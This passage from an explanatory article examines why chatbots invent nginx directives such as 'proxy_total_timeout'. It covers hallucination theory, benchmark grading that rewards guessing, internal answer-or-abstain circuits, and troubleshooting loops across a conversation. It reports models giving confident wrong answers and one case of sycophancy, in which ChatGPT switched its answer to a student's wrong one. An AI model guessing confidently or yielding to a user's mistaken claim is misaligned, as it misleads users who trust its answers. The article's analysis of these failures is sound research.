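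Some software changes much faster than nginx. *BYOS* (2025), which uses models to tune the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), notes that kernel options change every few months. It also lists nonexistent options as one of the problems with asking a model for kernel settings.

### Names that ought to exist

nginx can pass requests to several kinds of backend, and the names of its directives usually begin with the kind. A directive for ordinary web servers starts with `proxy_`, one for programs that use the FastCGI protocol starts with `fastcgi_`, and so on. The same endings recur across these families. Here are five endings checked against NGINX's list of directives from January 2025:

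| Ending | `proxy` | `fastcgi` | `uwsgi` | `scgi` | `grpc` | `memcached` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `_read_timeout` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `_hide_header` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `_request_buffering` | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| `_ssl_verify` | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| `_set_header` | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

Suppose a model has seen `proxy_read_timeout` thousands of times and `scgi_read_timeout` hardly ever. It can still produce the rarer name correctly by combining a familiar beginning with a familiar ending, as people do when they guess a command before looking it up. But the same step produces `grpc_request_buffering`, which doesn't exist. Of the 30 combinations in the table, 20 are real. That ratio depends on which endings one picks, but it shows how combining parts can be right often enough to be worth learning and still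 produce many false names.

The reasons for these gaps can't be inferred from the names. For instance, nginx has no `fastcgi_set_header` because it passes values to FastCGI programs with `fastcgi_param`. A model has to learn that separately.

No directive in the January 2025 list contains the word "total", so the model can't have copied the name `proxy_total_timeout` from a neighbouring family of directives. The names of the real timeouts follow a pattern in which one word varies, and the user's request for a limit on total time supplies that word. This is why an invented option so often seems to fit the question perfectly.

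The pattern can mislead even about common settings. nginx pairs `client_body_timeout` with `client_header_timeout`, and `client_body_buffer_size` with `client_header_buffer_size`. It has no `client_max_header_size`, though these pairs would lead someone to expect one to match `client_max_body_size`, which sets the largest request body nginx will accept. According to nginx's *Module ngx_http_core_module*, headers that don't fit in the normal buffer go into larger ones, which the user configures with `large_client_header_buffers`. The list of directives does include the similar name `http2_max_header_size`, which makes the false one even more plausible.

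Training text contains little that would correct such a guess. Manuals list real options, and hardly anyone writes a page saying that `client_max_header_size` doesn't exist. A model could treat a name's absence from its training text as a sign that the name is false, but many real names appear there only rarely, so a very rare directive and a nonexistent one can be hard to tell apart.

This explanation fits the results of Dasu and colleagues, in which models usually caught misspelled package names but accepted most correctly formed names of packages that don't exist. It is the least tested of the three explanations, because nobody seems to have varied a program's naming conventions and measured how the names a model invents change.

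### Why the causes are hard to separate

A new setting is usually also rare in the training text, and when a model hasn't learned it, the wrong answer often follows the program's naming pattern. One mistake can therefore have all three causes. Rarity could partly explain both the low scores on new features in *GitChameleon 2.0* and those on wrong-version options in Ciri.

These causes can occur separately. With HTTP/2 in nginx, the outdated line is probably more common in training text than the current one, which makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, and more text of the same kind would make the problem worse. With `client_max_header_size`, the software is popular and the error doesn't depend on a change between versions, so the naming pattern is the most likely cause. A model may also fail to mention a rare option in a program that has barely changed in ten years because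 it never learned that option.

Frequency is the best-supported explanation, because Gu and colleagues could check their models' answers against the full training text. It probably accounts for most of what models don't know about settings, although this is an inference from results on trivia. Version confusion clearly affects code, but it is unclear how many configuration errors it causes. In a study of Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from configuration files, schema changes explained few of the missing elements. Naming patterns have less effect on whether a model knows a setting than on what it writes when it doesn't, which helps explain why a wrong answer can look as natural as a right one.

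## Why does the model guess instead of saying it does not know?

A gap in a model's knowledge doesn't explain why it names a wrong directive, since it could answer "I don't know" instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces the guessing to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. The paper argues that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. A revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

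### Why a good predictor of text makes errors

A model that always outputs "I don't know" never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only copies true sentences from its training text. But both are poor at predicting new text, which is the aim of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that a model that predicts text well will also make errors.

They did this by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a finished statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. If there are E plausible errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

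error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The misclassification rate is the share of test items the model classifies wrongly, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements to which it assigns a probability above the 1/E cutoff and how often real text contains them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

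The proof treats the two mistakes a model can make on the test separately. A model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/E, so it will write that error more than 1/E of the time. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so accepting an error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate when writing as to its error rate on the test.

The model can also reject a true statement because it gave that statement a low probability. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they appear in real text. At most V of those statements are valid, and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/E. So these valid statements together make up at most V/E of its output, and the rest of its low-probability output must be false.

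Suppose 100 names look plausible for a program's obscure option, but only one is real. A model that has learned nothing about the option gives each name a probability of 1%. The cutoff is 1/99, or about 1.01%, so the model rejects all 100 names. It is right to reject the invented ones, but the test shows the real name half the time, so the model is wrong half the time. The formula then gives 2 × 50% − 1% − 0, or about 99%. This matches how often the model would pick an invented name if it had to write one, which is 99 times out of 100.

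### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face a question like that. The method uses the share of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose someone reads 100 forum posts, each about one configuration option, and 20 of the posts are about options that none of the others mention. The estimated chance that the next post is about an option missing from all 100 is then about 20%.

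Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because training text repeats them many times.

The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. If N is the number of training statements and s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else, then with at least 99% probability:

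error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training text for all software contains 100 million statements that match a task to the name of an option, and 20 million of them, or 20%, are the only mention of their option. If each task has one real name and 99 plausible wrong ones, the second term subtracts 2.0 percentage points from that 20% and the third subtracts 1.5. A calibrated model would then answer at least 16.5% of questions with an invented name. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 90 points, and the theorem would allow any error rate. The theorem therefore applies better to software as a whole than to the manual of one program.

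These errors don't have to involve the options that appear once, because a model can memorise a single mention. The 16.5% is based on the assumption that users ask about options as often as training text mentions them. If users mostly ask about obscure options, the rate would be higher.

The theorem's other assumptions are that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect even more hallucinations where these don't hold. The theorem applies however many "I don't know" answers the training text contains, so adding more would not remove the problem.

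The assumption that each right answer is random fits settings worst, because option names follow patterns that often let a model narrow the choice. The first formula gives only a minimum error rate, which for settings can be far below the real rate. Suppose a model narrows the 100 names to four, including the real one, and gives each a 25% probability. It will be wrong 75% of the time, but the formula's minimum is only about 2%. That minimum rises to 67% if only those four names count as plausible in the first place.

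### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training reduces hallucinations, and a developer could in principle train a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Developers use these scores to choose between training methods and to promote their models, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

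A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2):

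| Chance the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A model that has narrowed the name of an nginx directive to four equally likely options should therefore guess under the usual grading but abstain under the penalty for wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of them, SWE-bench, tests whether a model can fix real software problems and scores a wrong fix the same as an admission of uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user chats and may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

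Two older OpenAI models show how much the grading matters. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the researchers told the models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and did slightly better than o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

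They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

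Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how much it guesses. The four models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Objections to the theory

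Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, though people sometimes take the first part of the argument to mean that they are. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover, say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The theorem applies to calibrated models, and post-training can change calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good outputs. The theorem therefore explains where wrong answers come from, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

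Rarity also doesn't easily explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, since real publications usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues reply that their theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. Their reply matters for settings too, because rarity alone can't explain invented setting names in software as popular as nginx.

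The argument about grading has less direct support. Guessing earns a higher score, but the argument doesn't show how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from developers pursuing that score. If grading were the main cause, training a model with a penalty for errors should help. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and found no consistent improvement.

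Leaving the model unchanged and training a separate checker to decide whether to release each answer worked better. On trivia questions, the checker released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On a second set of questions, the checker again beat the filter but scored worse than refusing to answer anything.

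This is only weak evidence against Kalai and colleagues' argument. Terven and colleagues trained one fairly small model on 504 questions, and they mention an earlier project, TruthRL, that reported gains from rewarding abstention over error. But Terven and colleagues' results suggest a model also needs a good estimate of whether it is right, which a penalty doesn't supply.

Choosing the penalty is also hard. A wrong directive that `nginx -t` rejects wastes a minute of the user's time, while one that silently disables a security check could do far more harm. Stating the penalty in the question avoids this problem on a benchmark, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state one. Their theory also leaves out questions that depend on information missing from the prompt, such as any question about a setting that differs between versions when the user hasn't given the version.

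Documents and web search can fill gaps in what a model knows, but they don't change the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than admitting failure under right-or-wrong grading.

### What happens inside the model

The grading argument does not cover what happens inside the model. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of ten open-weight models to see what determines whether they answer or abstain. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi).

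The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ has general questions with no definite answer, and SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several facts, and a question is unanswerable when a document that supplies one of those facts is missing.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a raw score. Nguyen and colleagues define the commit-abstain margin as the highest score among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". A margin of zero or more favours answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained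 97.6% of the time.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. In pairs with one question of each kind, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. This rate ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also abstained on about 32% of the answerable questions.

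To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each of a model's components. These components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP sublayers, which process it at each word. The researchers tuned all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed every dial up and, in a separate run, down. Most dials moved easily, and the components whose dials did not made up the circuit, which typically contained about 5% of a model's components.

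A model processes text through a stack of layers. The components that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. When a model wrongly answered, the margin in favour of answering over abstaining kept growing until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the late correction was too small to reverse it. When a model correctly abstained, this margin also grew at first, then dropped sharply after about 80% of the way through.

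In other experiments, moderately strengthening the abstention components cut wrong commitments from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the answer-favouring components mostly made the models abstain less, when it should have made them abstain more. Those components seem to help a model tell the two kinds of question apart as well as push it towards answering.

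The circuit's activity is still useful for deciding whether the model should answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to make that decision from the activity, and it was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models were. Wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. This supports the view that models often have better information about whether they can answer than their replies reflect.

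Nguyen and colleagues also point to earlier studies of entity-recognition circuits, which respond to whether a name is familiar. When such a circuit misfires, the model can treat an unknown name as known and make up details about it. A name such as `proxy_total_timeout` might cause this kind of misfire because all its parts are familiar, but this is a guess, since the commit-abstain experiments did not use the names of settings. The experiments also did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so they don't explain why a model gives the wrong directive when a right one exists.

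### Current models differ widely

The newest commercial models vary greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. To calculate a model's hallucination rate, the firm takes the questions the model did not answer correctly and finds the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

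In the autumn of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's newest models guessed far more often, with November rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

These hallucination rates are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, which is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. That score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. A model that got as many right but guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would get about 24% wrong. Around 29% of its full answers would then be false, compared with 7% for Carbon.

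Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a general lack of knowledge doesn't explain why Astra guesses. A user may get more right answers from Astra than from a more cautious model, but also more invented ones when asking about something Astra never learned.

AA-Omniscience also puts part of Kalai and colleagues' advice into practice. Its net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The test is one of nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' main ranking, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains there partly to fewer hallucinations. The incentive is limited, though, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second despite its high hallucination rate.

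None of this shows how often these models invent settings. Artificial Analysis charts software-engineering results by programming language, but the charts compare models' net scores and don't give hallucination rates. A question about a programming language can also be much easier than one about an obscure server option.

### Why an assured tone is weak evidence

A language model can write a polished explanation of a setting even if it has learned nothing about it, whereas a person who explains one fluently, in the style of a manual, has usually read the manual. Grammar, formatting and an assured tone recur across millions of pages, so a model learns them well, but the name of a rare option may appear once or not at all.

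In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three got it wrong. ChatGPT said it could mean several things and that "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" was one of the most common. Claude said it was an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The mention of the stock exchange makes Claude's answer sound researched, but the model could produce that detail the same way it produced the name.

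Asking a model how sure it is helps only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. When a well-calibrated chatbot says it is 90% sure of a directive, it should be right about nine times out of ten. Terven and colleagues cite research showing that the confidence models express in words is often too high. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard set of expert questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025. Those models are now old, and the questions were far harder than most questions about settings.

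Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday with that instruction, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The disagreement between those dates was a better warning than the tone of any one answer. A user can run a similar check by asking for a directive in several separate conversations and comparing the names. Matching names are only weak evidence that the directive exists, since models often repeat the same invented name. The lack of a caveat is weak evidence too, because most of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues recorded had none.

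## Why does troubleshooting advice repeat itself?

Chatbots often return to their first suggestion a few messages after the user has said it failed. A wrong first answer would do little harm if the chatbot found a better one as soon as the user reported the failure.

A chatbot's diagnosis is usually kept only in the text of the conversation, which the model receives again and continues each time the user sends a message. If `proxy_read_timeout` was named as the cause in the first reply, that reply is part of the input for the second. Text about a suspected setting usually goes on to discuss that setting, so the model is more likely to suggest a higher value or a restart than a cause nobody has mentioned. Each new reply then adds more text about the same theory to the input.

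The user's reports do little to counter this repetition. "Still not working" is three words next to several hundred words of explanation, and it rules out very little, because the fix may have been wrong, or right but typed into the wrong file.

### Four suspects and a fifth cause

Suppose a user writes, "My report page times out. How do I fix it in nginx?" The report takes 45 seconds to generate. A load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers, sits in front of nginx and closes any connection that stays silent for 30 seconds. The user hasn't mentioned the load balancer, and the chatbot considers only four other causes.

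Assume that a fix works 90% of the time when its diagnosis is right, since users sometimes mistype a line. A failed fix then multiplies the probability of its cause by 0.1, and rescaling makes the four add up to 100% again. The chatbot always tries the most probable cause next:

| Possible cause | At the start | After 1 failed fix | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `proxy_read_timeout` is too short | 50% | 9% | 15% | 26% | 50% |
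| the backend stops long requests | 25% | 45% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| the database cancels long queries | 15% | 27% | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| `proxy_send_timeout` is too short | 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% | 10% |

After four failures, the probabilities are back where they began, because each one has been multiplied by 0.1 once. So the best next suggestion is to change `proxy_read_timeout` again. This chatbot has used every report correctly but still repeats itself, because the load balancer was never on its list.

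Giving an unlisted cause some initial probability helps, but slowly. If the load balancer starts at 2% and the other four causes share the remaining 98% in the same proportions as before, four failed fixes raise it to 17%, while `proxy_read_timeout` is at 42%. The load balancer becomes the most likely cause only after six failures, and that assumes a repeated fix has an independent 90% chance of working.

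A single line from nginx's access log would help more. nginx records status 499 when the sender of a request closes the connection before nginx has answered. If that status appears 90% of the time when the load balancer is at fault and 1% of the time otherwise, seeing it raises the probability that the load balancer is at fault from 2% to 65%. The other causes usually leave different traces, such as 504 when an nginx timeout expires or 502 when the backend drops the connection. The line can also add a cause that wasn't on the list, because text about status 499 often mentions load balancers.

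Other observations can break the loop. A page that fails after 30 seconds doesn't match nginx's default 60-second limits. An "unknown directive" error means changing the value won't help. If nginx rejects `http2 on;`, the version number shows whether the server is too old to support it.

A real model doesn't keep a table like this one, and it can do worse than the example suggests. Its earlier replies can lead it back to its first theory even when the user's reports count against that theory.

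### What happens when facts arrive one at a time

People asking for help rarely give every relevant fact at the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour and how fast they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, both whole and in pieces.

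Models scored 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages. When they received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. The task closest to configuring software was writing API calls, which are commands to another program that need exact names and values. On this task, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to 36.3%.

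The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their scores in good runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models committing to an answer too early. A model fills in the missing facts with assumptions, gives a full solution and then builds on it even after the user supplies the real facts. Models also relied most on the first and last messages, so they could overlook a version number mentioned halfway through. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third longer, so they could contain more assumptions.

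All these models are now old. The simulated user also only added facts and never reported trying a fix, so the experiment is better evidence of how the loop starts than of how it continues. A later study, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), looks at users who also change what they want during the conversation.

Newer models still have trouble. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested nine of them on 490 scenarios with a simulated user who responds to the model's answers. In one scenario, a beginner's stock-tracking spreadsheet grows message by message into a system for several shops, and the user finally asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. A good answer points out that the timeline is unrealistic. The best model, Kimi-K3, passed 60% of the scenarios, and the worst passed 43%.

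Chen and colleagues then checked whether the conversation itself was causing the failures. They took 320 cases that four models had consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final question into one prompt. Half of the failures became consistent successes. The researchers did the same with 342 cases that the models had consistently passed:

| What the final answer had to do | Failures that became successes | Successes that stayed successes |
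|---|---|---|
| keep track of facts that changed | 81% | 91% |
| satisfy limits given at different times | 78% | 92% |
| put a firm rule above a preference | 55% | 73% |
| notice that a plan had outgrown the user's means | 34% | 55% |
| go back to an unsettled decision | 2% | 14% |

The first two rows are encouraging for a user whose facts are scattered over a long chat. But dropping a wrong diagnosis may be more like returning to an unsettled decision, where a single prompt hardly ever helped. The prompt also spoiled many conversations that had gone well, although the 14% comes from only 22 cases.

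The most direct evidence that earlier replies influence later ones comes from another experiment by Chen and colleagues. They gave a model another model's full conversation about the same scenario and asked it only for the final answer. When the other model had passed, 62.5% of the receiving model's failures turned into passes, and when the other model had failed, 60.4% of the receiving model's passes turned into failures. No results changed when a model received its own conversation from an earlier run.

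About a sixth of the scenarios concern digital and technical support, but even these aren't quite troubleshooting, because they test whether a model respects the user's requirements and don't require it to find a hidden fault.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

A chatbot could remove only the mistake and keep the useful parts of a conversation if it could locate the mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." The assistant interprets this as before 6 p.m., and every flight it offers from then on is wrong. When the traveller rejects one, the assistant can tell that this flight is wrong but not which of its earlier conclusions caused the error.

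The same can happen with a server. A user says "I restarted it", meaning the backend, and the chatbot concludes that nginx has loaded the new configuration. It then stops considering that nginx may still be using the old one.

Morosini and colleagues built a program called Loci to find such mistakes. For each possible target, such as each flight on sale, it works out which of the assistant's earlier conclusions would have to be false if that target were the right one. A conclusion that rules out many likely targets becomes suspect. Depending on how suspect it is, Loci leaves the conclusion alone, prompts the user to confirm it, or deletes it.

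The researchers tested Loci on games of twenty questions, in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. When they planted errors at the highest rate, Loci's top suspect was a real error 74% of the time, against 63% for the best simpler method. In free conversation, where the assistant made its own mistakes, Loci needed about 8 more turns to reach the answer after a wrong guess, compared with about 20 for the best simpler method.

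The assistant was bad at finding its own mistakes. The researchers asked it to rank its earlier conclusions by how likely they were to be wrong, then checked them with the user in that order. Recovery took much longer than with Loci's ranking, perhaps because whatever led the model to misread an answer also affects its diagnosis. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old, so a current chatbot may do better. Still, asking a chatbot "Where did you go wrong?" may not find the faulty step.

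Loci also needs a complete list of possible targets. An airline has such a list, but someone troubleshooting a server usually doesn't. In the nginx example, the problem was that the actual cause was missing from the list.

### Repeating, switching and giving in

Advice can fail over a conversation in several ways that need different remedies, and the most obvious is repetition. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, collected the chat logs of 36 undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. One student was trying to find the numbers that a loop in an assembly-language program would accept. The student wrote "thats still wrong", and some twenty messages later listed two sequences that had failed. ChatGPT apologised and explained the loop again. When the student said that this was wrong too, ChatGPT apologised again and said it had misunderstood the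 code. After another failure, it asked for the complete code. The conversation ran to 91 turns, and the student never came back to the topic.

In a different chat with the same student, ChatGPT miscalculated an average as 11. The student asked "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologised and agreed in its next reply. Both replies contain an apology, but only the second student message contained the answer.

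Apologies may also keep people in a conversation that isn't solving their problem. Among these students, apologies were the strongest predictor of heavier use the following week. Ammari and colleagues think this is because an apology often came with a successful correction, but their data can't show cause and effect.

Diagnosing faults in cloud systems is closer to configuring software. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the alerts from failures in two systems and asked for the three most likely explanations. Even the best model included the right component and type of fault among its three only 36% of the time on the easier system and 9% on the harder one. GPT-5 then labelled the reasoning errors in 3,073 of the models' records.

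Three of the errors the paper checked for make up the loop described here: settling on one explanation too early, keeping a claim after evidence has contradicted it, and repeating the same reasoning without making progress. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the share of correct diagnoses. Hard cases might cause both the looping and the wrong answers, so fixing the loop wouldn't necessarily recover the whole drop. Some of the models could look up data themselves, so automated agents can get stuck too.

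Switching between unrelated fixes, rather than repeating one, can be good troubleshooting if each fix tests a different cause and the user undoes it when it fails. Otherwise the failed changes pile up until the server has a new fault as well as the old one. A similar problem occurs in programming. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 40% to 73% of tasks, models broke something that had worked earlier over seven rounds of requested changes. Returning to the last working version and retrying whenever a test failed reduced the damage.

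A chatbot can also give in to the user's own theory, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. One of the students kept insisting on the wrong answer to a multiple-choice statistics question, and ChatGPT changed its answer three times, ending on the student's. About a hundred turns later, the student insisted on a misspelled file extension, but ChatGPT did not change its answer.

When a user offers a correction such as "Isnt it 12.167?", a chatbot can check it by redoing the calculation. It can't check "it must be the cache" without seeing the server, so it may agree, and its next five suggestions may all be about caching. Users can reduce this risk by reporting what they saw separately from what they think caused it.

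### When a longer conversation helps

A long conversation isn't harmful in itself. People who troubleshoot well ask questions, and each answer narrows the search. In *TurnFlow*, all nine models passed at least 87% of the scenarios that required tracking changing facts, so they don't simply lose track of what users tell them. On HalluHard, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in legal questions but fell in coding. In Misra and colleagues' version tests, models also did clearly better when they were given the error from a failed attempt.

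A message that quotes an error or gives a status code can rule out several causes, while "still not working" is mostly evidence against the last fix. So after a fix fails, it often helps for the chatbot to ask a question, such as which status code nginx logged for the request, before suggesting another change. The user can also ask the chatbot which observation would best distinguish between the remaining causes.

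### Starting afresh

When a chatbot keeps repeating the same advice, the user can start a new conversation and describe the whole problem in one message. Laban and colleagues recommend this in the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). On four of their test tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces of an instruction in one message and 59.1% when it received them one at a time. When the user listed everything again at the end of the same conversation and said that the earlier answers were wrong, the score rose only to 76.6%. The remaining 14-point gap suggests that the earlier replies still hurt the model's performance even when it had all the information.

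The description has to include what the user has learned. In Morosini and colleagues' guessing games, starting again with only the rejected guess took about 42 more turns on average, compared with 8 for Loci. The gap was smaller in hotel and restaurant bookings, at 3.2 turns compared with 2.6, because the assistant could recover each lost detail with one question. A server problem can resemble either case, depending on how hard it was to get the facts.

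For the report page, a good description could be:

> nginx 1.28 sits between a load balancer and a backend. A report that takes 45 seconds to generate always fails after 30 seconds. Raising `proxy_read_timeout` and `proxy_send_timeout` to 300 seconds made no difference. nginx logs status 499 for the failed request. What could be closing the connection?

This message includes the failed fixes as facts and leaves out the chatbot's theories about them. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot to combine the user's messages into one. That saves typing, but the user should check the result, since the chatbot can include a wrong diagnosis as if the user had reported it. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, proposes software that condenses the history in the background, which would carry a similar risk.

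Pasting in every available log isn't ideal either. When Riddell and colleagues withheld error logs or performance measurements, the models' diagnoses got worse. But withholding traces, which record how requests pass between services, often improved the diagnoses, apparently because the long, noisy traces distracted the models from rarer signals. A few lines from around the time of the failure are probably more useful than the whole file.

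Starting a new conversation may not help if the user asks the same vague question again, because the chatbot will probably start from the same four causes. The chatbot also can't recall a setting that the model never learned. Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeat what they make up, so a new conversation about limiting total request time could easily suggest `proxy_total_timeout` again.

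## How does supplying the documentation change the answer?

The manual can supply a setting that the model never learned, which a new conversation can't do. Documentation helps most with obscure settings. For popular ones, it adds little and can turn a right answer into a wrong one if the software fetches the wrong page.

### From the manual to the prompt

Suppose a user asks, "Does `proxy_read_timeout` limit the whole response?" and the chatbot can search nginx's manual. Much of retrieval grounding happens before the user asks, starting with software that splits the manual into passages. The simplest way is to cut every few hundred words, but a cut can separate a directive's name from the sentence that explains it. The entries for `proxy_read_timeout` and `proxy_send_timeout` are worded so similarly that, without headings, one could easily be mistaken for the other.

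In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making each passage the complete documentation of one endpoint, a single operation a web service offers. For nginx, the equivalent is one passage per directive.

The software then builds an index. A word index records which passages contain each word. An embedding index uses a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software either looks up the question's words in the word index or turns the question into numbers and finds the passages with the closest numbers.

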